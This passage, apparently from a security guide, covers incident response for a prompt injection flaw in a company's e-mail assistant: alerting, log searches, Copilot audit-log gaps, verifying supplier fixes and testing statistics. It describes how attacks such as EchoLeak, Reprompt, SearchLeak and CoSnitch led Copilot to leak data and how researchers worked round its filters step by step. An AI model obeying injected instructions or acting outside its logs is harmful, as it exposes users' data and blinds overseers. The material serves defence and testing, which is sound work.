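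If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take almost 42 staff hours a day, or more than five people working full time. On one day in 20, they would check every alarm and still miss the attack. Raising detection to 100% would still leave about 500 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more, but even then only about one alarm in 54 would be real.

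Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

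With narrower permissions, the organisation can define alerts that need much less guesswork. When the assistant could email anyone, a message to a new address was usually a reply to a new customer. Now that it can't send email, every attempt to send is worth checking. If four employees a day still ask it to send something out of habit, staff can easily check those four alerts. They can also check every connection to an unlisted address and every request for the finance mailbox.

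These alerts also help catch attacks early. David C expects attackers will often have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal them while they are still experimenting. However, the alerts only catch attempts at forbidden actions. False bank details in an ordinary draft would not trigger them, so employees still need to confirm such details another way.

### Searching past logs

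The company also has to find out whether anyone used the flaw before 1 June. It should search from the first date the assistant had both the vulnerability and the permission an attacker would need. If the assistant could read outside mail from February but could not send any until 14 April, the search for letters stolen by e-mail starts on 14 April, and the search for misleading summaries starts in February.

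The quickest way to find an attack is usually to start with its possible effects and work back to the cause. The company can look first for messages to recipients it had never written to, then for unusual attachments, deleted messages and new forwarding rules. For each suspicious action, it checks which messages the model had just read. A search for known attack phrases would miss reworded ones.

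The company should compare records from different systems. If the gateway logged 1,204 messages from the assistant and the mail service logged 1,211 from the same account, the company has to explain the other seven. The gateway may have failed to record them, or someone may have used the token without going through the gateway. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends several independent monitoring systems whose results operators can check against each other.

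The company should also run its search on the tests it carried out on 1 June. If the search misses a known incident, finding nothing in April is little evidence that no incident occurred.

The case record should state the period each log covers. For example, the mail service's log may go back to February while the gateway's starts on 3 May. If neither contains anything suspicious, the company can write "no unexplained messages found since 14 April", but should enter "unknown" for what the model read before 3 May.

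### How far to trust the supplier's logs

The supplier of an assistant built into office software often runs both the assistant and the log of its activity. In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording this in the customer's audit log (Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*). A user could also cause this deliberately, so an employee leaving for a competitor could have read confidential files without the log showing which ones.

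Korman reported the flaw on 4 July. By his account, Microsoft rated it "important", planned to complete the fix on 17 August and assigned no CVE identifier because customers did not have to do anything. He says Microsoft also told him on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. Heise's *AI assistant* retells his account and contains no separate statement from Microsoft.

There is better evidence that the flaw existed. Heise reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI company, described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. As with the later test of Copilot's confidentiality labels, there was no result from before the fix for comparison.

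The number of incomplete records is less clear. Korman argues that most organisations with Copilot probably had gaps in their logs, because he found the fault by accident, but he gives no count. The accounts describe missing information, although Heise's headline calls the logs "falsified", which suggests that someone put false information in them.

Korman describes an empty log, while Office 365 IT Pros describes a log entry without the file's name. If Office 365 IT Pros is right, a customer could look for Copilot entries that list no file, although many of these would come from harmless questions that needed no file.

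A customer that searched the audit log for everyone who opened a confidential document before 18 August 2025 might therefore have missed people who read it through Copilot. The ordinary file-access events would not have shown them either, because Microsoft records Copilot's use of a file separately. Office 365 IT Pros lists two other records to compare, one in users' mailboxes and one available through an API. These are useful but not fully independent, because Microsoft produces them too.

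A second case shows that a repaired log can fail again. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examined Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025 Datadog changed a test agent's settings, waited 24 hours and found that the log was missing four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. Someone with editing rights could have given anonymous users access to an agent and turned off conversation recording without leaving a record of either change.

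Datadog confirmed in October that Microsoft had fixed all four, but two were missing again in November. By March 2026 they still did not appear consistently, and Microsoft's engineers had told Datadog they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, but Microsoft's customers can run similar tests themselves. For earlier periods, Datadog suggests searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and for agents being created or deleted. These records can show who was using the tool, but not which settings they changed.

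The e-mail company should test its suppliers' logs in the same way, by performing a few harmless actions and checking that each one appears. It should repeat the test every few months and after major updates.

### Who may stop the service

Someone must be able to act on an alert at once, including at night. In the Drift breach, the attacker copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. The company should name the people who may suspend the assistant without asking a manager, and give them the access to do so. Here they could be the security employee on duty and the contractor who runs the gateway. Restarting the assistant is less urgent, so it can require approval from both the case owner and the head of customer service.

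Even the fastest employee may need more than three minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an AI system's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An attacker could deliberately trigger such a rule to shut the service down. For most alerts, the company could therefore have the gateway block tool calls while the assistant continues to summarise mail. It could reserve automatic suspension for stronger signs, such as a valid token used from an unknown address.

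The company should practise stopping the assistant and time how long it takes. The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends having a way to restore the last known safe state. For the e-mail assistant, that means keeping a copy of the last trusted settings where the assistant can't change them. Otherwise, staff may restart it with a forwarding rule or instruction that an attacker added.

### Removing temporary measures

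Each temporary measure needs an owner, a review date and a condition for removal. Without these, an employee may remove a restriction too early because it seems to have no purpose, or leave it in place for years after everyone has forgotten the reason.

| Temporary measure | Owner | First review | Condition for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only to the enquiries inbox | Mail administrator | 15 June | The company has verified the fix, and a team has shown that it needs another mailbox |
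| No sending, deleting, moving or rule-making | Head of customer service | 8 June | For sending, approval by an employee is in place and has passed its test; the other rights do not return |
| Web, calendar and database tools off | IT contractor | 15 June | The company has verified the fix, and a team has asked for the particular tool |
| Temporary firewall rule and plain-text display | IT contractor | 29 June | Permanent versions are in place and have passed the same tests |
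| One-hour tokens under an emergency setting | Mail administrator | 29 June | The company's normal token policy has the same limits |
| Employee approval of every message, if sending resumes | Head of customer service | One week after sending resumes | The company has verified the fix, and a wrong message could do little harm |
| Suspension, if used | Case owner | Every working day | The narrower measures have passed their tests, and staff have removed any rules an attacker left |

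A measure should stay in place if its review date passes without a decision. If the owner has left or is away, the deputy named in the case record takes over. Temporary exceptions need an end date. For example, if the company lets the sales team use the web tool for a trade fair, the gateway should withdraw that access automatically when the fair ends.

At each review, the owner checks that the restriction still works and asks staff how they are coping with it. If staff are getting around it, the company may need to loosen the restriction or provide a safer alternative. If nobody has missed the calendar tool in six weeks, the assistant didn't need it and the company should leave it off.

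The company should restore permissions one at a time. For example, it might restore the assistant's access to one mailbox and watch the alerts for a week before adding another. If it restored everything at once and the assistant then misbehaved, staff would not know which permission to withdraw. The old permissions were also broader than the assistant's task required, so the company should check each one against the task before restoring it.

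## Verifying that a fix works

Most of the temporary restrictions on the e-mail assistant stay in place until the company verifies a fix. Suppose the supplier writes on Monday 20 July that it has fixed the prompt injection flaw the company found on 1 June. The supplier's message supports only the first of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What a customer of a hosted service cannot observe |
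|---|---|---|
| The supplier released a fix | An advisory, release notes or a written statement from the supplier | What the supplier changed, and whether the change removes the flaw or only makes attacks harder |
| The fix reached this deployer | For installed software, the version or file hash of every running copy; for a hosted service, a statement that covers the deployer's account and region | Which servers handle its requests, and what they run |
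| The reported attack no longer works | Repeated failures of the original test in a set-up where it used to succeed | Why the attack fails |
| Close variants no longer work | Failed attempts that change the wording, route or aim of the attack | The supplier's own tests, and attacks that other people have found |

Evidence that a supplier has begun releasing a fix is weak evidence that the fix has reached a particular organisation's systems. In the Copilot confidential e-mail fault, for example, Microsoft's fix had still not reached some systems more than two weeks after the rollout began.

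An attack can also stop working when nobody has fixed the flaw. If the company calls the model by an alias and the supplier points the alias to a new snapshot, the hostile e-mail from June may fail because the new model happens to respond to it differently. The supplier may also have added a filter that blocks that e-mail and little else. In both cases the system would pass the original test, but a reworded e-mail might still succeed.

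### EchoLeak and the date of its fix

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, discovered by the security company Aim Security. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve that e-mail, Copilot could follow the instructions and pass internal information to the outsider. Aim Security's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), explains that the attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including earlier chats and any mail or files it had retrieved. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send e-mail by itself, and that the data left when the employee's software displayed the answer. Removing permission to send e-mail would therefore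 not have helped.

Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the message or follow a link. The attack began when the employee asked Copilot about something the e-mail mentioned, as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* is less accurate, giving the impression that Copilot processed incoming mail without prompting. A tester who sent the e-mail and only waited would have seen nothing happen, even before the fix.

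Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. Accounts differ on what happened in between. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further security issues in May. The Decoder reports that Microsoft rolled out a first fix in April, while Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, reports that a fix was ready by April but delayed. Both draw on Goldman's article, and Gruss's words fit either version, so it is unclear whether the April change ever reached customers.

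Microsoft most likely finished repairing EchoLeak in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finalised the patch that month, and Reddy and Gujral also date the server-side fix to May. June dates probably come from Microsoft's advisory, since The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* notes that Microsoft added the vulnerability to its list of June updates. The advisory text, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives no repair date and states only that Microsoft had already "fully mitigated" the vulnerability.

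The CVE record does not establish when the fix was complete either. The copy at GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 April 2025 and published the record on 11 June, but neither step required a finished fix. The record has only a dash in place of the affected version, and a tag marks the product as an exclusively hosted service. A customer could therefore enter in its case record "first attempt April; probably completed in May; complete by 11 June according to Microsoft". 11 June is the safer end date for a search of past logs. The search would still have gaps, because until August 2025 Copilot's audit log did not record every file Copilot used.

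Microsoft told customers that they did not need to take any action, which was true of the repair because Microsoft made it on its own servers. The wording is standard. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a notice about another Copilot flaw, has "Not required" in the field for customer action because the vulnerability needs no customer action "to resolve". Microsoft's *CVE-2026-58617 M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, about a flaw in the Copilot app for iPhones, has "Required" in the same field. The field covers only the customer's part in the repair, so customers still have to decide for themselves whether to search their logs, run a test or narrow what Copilot can retrieve.

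On the public evidence, the first claim about EchoLeak's fix is well supported and the second is plausible, because Microsoft changed a service that it runs for everyone. For the third, Goldman reports that Aim held back its research until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. Aim was presumably satisfied, but Ravia does not describe anyone repeating the attack after the fix. The fourth claim has the least support, because Microsoft's own engineers found more problems after their first attempt and nobody has published a test of variants against the final version.

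Microsoft said no customer had been affected, without explaining how it knew. CISA's assessment of 14 June 2025, in the CVE record, also lists no known exploitation.

EchoLeak also shows a limit of local controls. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Customers also had no warning before June, so they could not have started an interim mitigation. A standing control on which files Copilot could retrieve would not have stopped the attack, but it would have reduced the amount of data exposed.

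### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

On 15 June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to steal data through Copilot. A day later, *Microsoft Addresses Critical EchoLeak Vulnerability in M365 Copilot AI* (Miller, 2026) described EchoLeak as a recently fixed flaw that could expose two-factor authentication codes. The article gives EchoLeak's CVE number and severity score, but the detail about the codes appears in Varonis's account of SearchLeak. A customer reading the article might conclude that the 2025 fix for EchoLeak had failed.

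Varonis has reported three such flaws, two of them in the consumer version of Copilot.

| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | Known dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the attacker's e-mail | Reported January 2025; fixed by 11 June 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Reported August 2025; fixed by 13 January 2026 |
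| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | CVE identifier assigned 4 June 2026; fixed in early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Reported December 2025; fixed 18 August 2026 |

The Reprompt attack does not show that the EchoLeak fix failed. According to Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), the attack did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot and did not require the victim to type a question. Windows Central gives the dates of the report and the patch.

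SearchLeak is a closer comparison because it affected the business product and could expose similar data. But it began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address rather than an e-mail that Copilot retrieved, and Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes two of its three parts as classic web security bugs. Microsoft fixed it on its servers, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, and administrators again had nothing to do. SearchLeak was most likely a separate flaw with a similar effect, though only Microsoft can see whether the two shared any code.

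The flaws are still related. EchoLeak let data out through a Microsoft service that Copilot trusted, and SearchLeak appears to be the flaw behind Okemwa's report of data leaking through Bing. Even if Microsoft had fully closed the route EchoLeak used, attackers could still have used other trusted services in the same way.

Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch have a different feature in common: a link can open Copilot with a request already filled in. Varonis reported CoSnitch before Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January, so it did not find CoSnitch by getting round that fix. But the fix left CoSnitch usable for another seven months. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* dates the repair to 18 August. *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026) calls it a "final fix", which may mean that Microsoft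 had made partial ones before. Anyone who repeated the Reprompt attack in February would have seen it fail, even though CoSnitch, a closely related attack, still worked.

EchoLeak resembled an older flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024), a paper on prompt injection, describes a vulnerability a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February of that year. That attack also started with an e-mail and could take information from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, and about six months later Aim reported an attack that needed no click. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of earlier attacks. The 2024 fix may well have stopped the attack Microsoft knew about, but it did not protect customers from the next version.

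Severity scores are a poor guide to how thoroughly to test such repairs. Microsoft labelled both EchoLeak and SearchLeak critical, but scored the first 9.3 and the second 6.5. NVD gave both 7.5, according to GCVE and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

### How many clean tests are enough

Because prompt injection succeeds only some of the time, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a fix works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

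Suppose that in June the assistant obeyed the hostile e-mail in 10 of 50 attempts, or 20%. A fix that does nothing would still have a 10.7% chance (0.8^10) of passing a ten-attempt test, in which the assistant must not obey the e-mail even once. The 20% is also only an estimate, and if the true rate was 12%, which would also fit the June result, a useless fix would pass 28% of the time.

The same formula gives the highest attack success rate that is still plausible after a test in which no attack succeeded. The usual measure is the *95% upper bound*, the success rate at which a test would produce no successes only 5% of the time.

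| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 99% |
| 100 | Just under 3% | 95% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 clean attempts, and even a 1% success rate is high for an attack that is so easy to repeat. At that rate, someone who sent 100 hostile e-mails would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The company should therefore choose the number of attempts based on the harm one success could do. Fifty-nine might be enough for an assistant that only writes drafts, but even 1,000 clean attempts would be a weak reason to remove employee approval for one that can send confidential letters.

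These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but repeated prompts often aren't. With some settings, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same text every time, so 299 repeats amount to little more than one test. A service may also return a stored answer, or carry information over from earlier in a session. If the supplier has repaired only some of its servers, all the tests run in one afternoon may go to a repaired one. The supplier's abuse detection may also block the test account after the first few attempts, and later attempts would then fail because of the block rather than the fix.

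The company can reduce these problems by starting a new session for each attempt and spreading the tests over different days, times of day and accounts. If it makes ten attempts in each of 30 sessions, and all ten attempts in a session always give the same result, it should count 30 attempts rather than 300, which raises the upper bound from about 1% to about 10%.

### Attackers who adapt

The bounds apply only to the attack the company tested. Even if the original e-mail failed in all 299 attempts, a reworded one could succeed every time, and an attacker can search for the wording that works best.

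Aim's researchers got past every protection in their way when they attacked Copilot, although each had stopped a simpler version of the attack. They spent about three months studying the product, which already had a detector for hostile instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of permitted destinations. When one protection stopped an attempt, they looked for a way round it. Their first working version needed the user to click a link, a later one needed the user to accept an invitation, and the last needed neither.

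Varonis obtained a similar result with Reprompt. Copilot removed the researchers' test secret from the first request to an outside server, but not from later ones. Varonis recommends that suppliers keep safeguards in place through repeated and follow-up actions.

Both companies sell protection for AI systems, and both reported successful attacks. Neither says how often its attacks succeeded over many attempts or how many defences held, so their results can't show how often a determined attacker would succeed against other products. They do show that a safeguard can pass a test with a fixed set of attacks but fail when the tester adapts the attacks to what the safeguard blocks.

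A deployer should ask how the supplier tested its fix. A claim that the fix "blocked 99% of attacks" is much stronger evidence if the testers knew how the defence worked and could change their attacks after each failure.

### A safe test

The company first checks that its contract and the supplier's published rules allow the test, and tells the supplier's security contact when the test will run. It uses only its own accounts. If another customer's information appears, the tester stops at once, keeps the evidence in the restricted case folder and reports the exposure.

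The company then sets up a separate copy of the assistant with a fake mailbox, fake letters and a recipient address that the company controls. The copy has the same model, system prompt and tools that the live assistant had on 1 June, including permission to send mail. Testing the live assistant would be misleading because the mail service now refuses to send its messages, so the attack would seem to fail even if the supplier had fixed nothing.

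The result from June is the baseline. Customers often lack one, as with EchoLeak, which Microsoft repaired before telling them about it. For installed software, the company can recreate a baseline by running the old release on an isolated machine. For a hosted model, an older snapshot may still be available, though the supplier may have changed the filters around it. If the company can't obtain a baseline, it should note this in the record, since a clean result might then mean only that the test never worked.

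The tester runs the original case first and then the variants, changing one thing at a time, such as the language, where the instruction appears, the task the employee gives the assistant or the harm the instruction is meant to cause. A tester with the time and skill can then try to get round whatever blocked the earlier attempts. The tester uses the mail service's log, not the assistant's reply, to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

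The last tests use ordinary e-mails, because a fix can make the assistant too cautious. It might, for instance, ignore a customer's legitimate request to forward an invoice to accounts. Reddy and Gujral note that keeping outside messages away from Copilot would restore a security boundary but could leave out relevant information.

The e-mail company's results might look like this:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
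|---|---|---|
| Original hostile e-mail | Succeeded in 10 of 50 | Succeeded in 0 of 299 |
| Same instruction in an attachment | Succeeded in 8 of 50 | Succeeded in 0 of 100 |
| Same instruction in another language | Succeeded in 9 of 50 | Succeeded in 4 of 100 |
| Ordinary e-mails with genuine requests | Usable draft in 47 of 50 | Usable draft in 39 of 50 |

The original attack's success rate has fallen from 20% to probably below 1%, so the supplier has evidently changed something that matters. But the translated version still works, so the company keeps the case at "supplier says fixed" and does not restore the assistant's permission to send. It privately sends the translated version to the supplier. It also reports that usable drafts have fallen from 94% to 78%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce and one that might lead staff to look for another tool.

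The company records the counts along with the date, tester, model snapshot, settings, region and number of separate sessions. It keeps the hostile test e-mails in the restricted folder because they are working attacks until the supplier deals with them.

### When the deployer cannot test

Some suppliers forbid security tests, and customers cannot check for themselves whether some flaws, such as a fault in how the supplier separates customers' data internally, have been fixed. A deployer can ask for permission to run one narrow test on its own account with invented data, which a supplier may grant even if its general terms prohibit testing. If the supplier refuses, the deployer should not run the test, because it could breach the contract and might expose other customers' data.

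The deploying organisation can ask the supplier for its test results and whether the person who reported the flaw has checked the repair. An independent assessor may be able to inspect systems that the supplier won't open to customers. A test summary with dates, versions and numbers of attempts is much better evidence than a statement that the problem is "resolved".

The deployer can also retest its own limits on mail and outbound connections, since these tests need no access to the model. If those limits hold, a failed fix can do less harm.

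Any claim without evidence remains "unknown" in the record. That may be acceptable for a low-risk use. For a serious risk, the company should keep its restrictions. If these make the assistant too limited to be useful, the company should consider another supplier or give up that use. A lack of complaints since the fix is weak evidence that it works, because employees may not notice a successful data theft.

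### Closing and reopening a case

The company can close the case once it has evidence for each of the four claims, or has recorded why it can't get any, and a named person has accepted the remaining risk. Before closing the case, it must also finish searching past logs, replace any exposed keys and make any notifications required by law. It should also remove each interim mitigation or make it permanent.

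Testing can never cover every variant of a prompt injection, so the company might close the case with the entry "reported attack and tested variants no longer work; other injections remain possible" and keep employee approval for outgoing mail as a standing control.

Several events should prompt a new test:

- The supplier changes the model snapshot, or the company changes the system prompt, tools or permissions.
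- A researcher publishes an attack on the same feature, or on a related product from the same supplier.
- The supplier corrects its advisory or announces a second fix.
- A set period has passed, for example three months.

Testing periodically is worthwhile because fixes can stop working, as two of the fixes to Copilot Studio's logs did. Testing the related product matters because it can have the same kind of flaw. Varonis correctly told business customers in January 2026 that Reprompt did not affect them, but its account of SearchLeak, republished by the Cloud Security Alliance, shows that the business product's search page had a similar weakness in how it handled links.

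The company reopens the old case if the original attack or a close variant succeeds again, or if it finds evidence that someone used the flaw before the fix. If an attack uses a different route, the company opens a new case that refers to the old one. A customer with a closed EchoLeak case would have opened a new case for SearchLeak in June 2026 and used the old record to find which staff had Copilot, what it could retrieve and which tests to run again.
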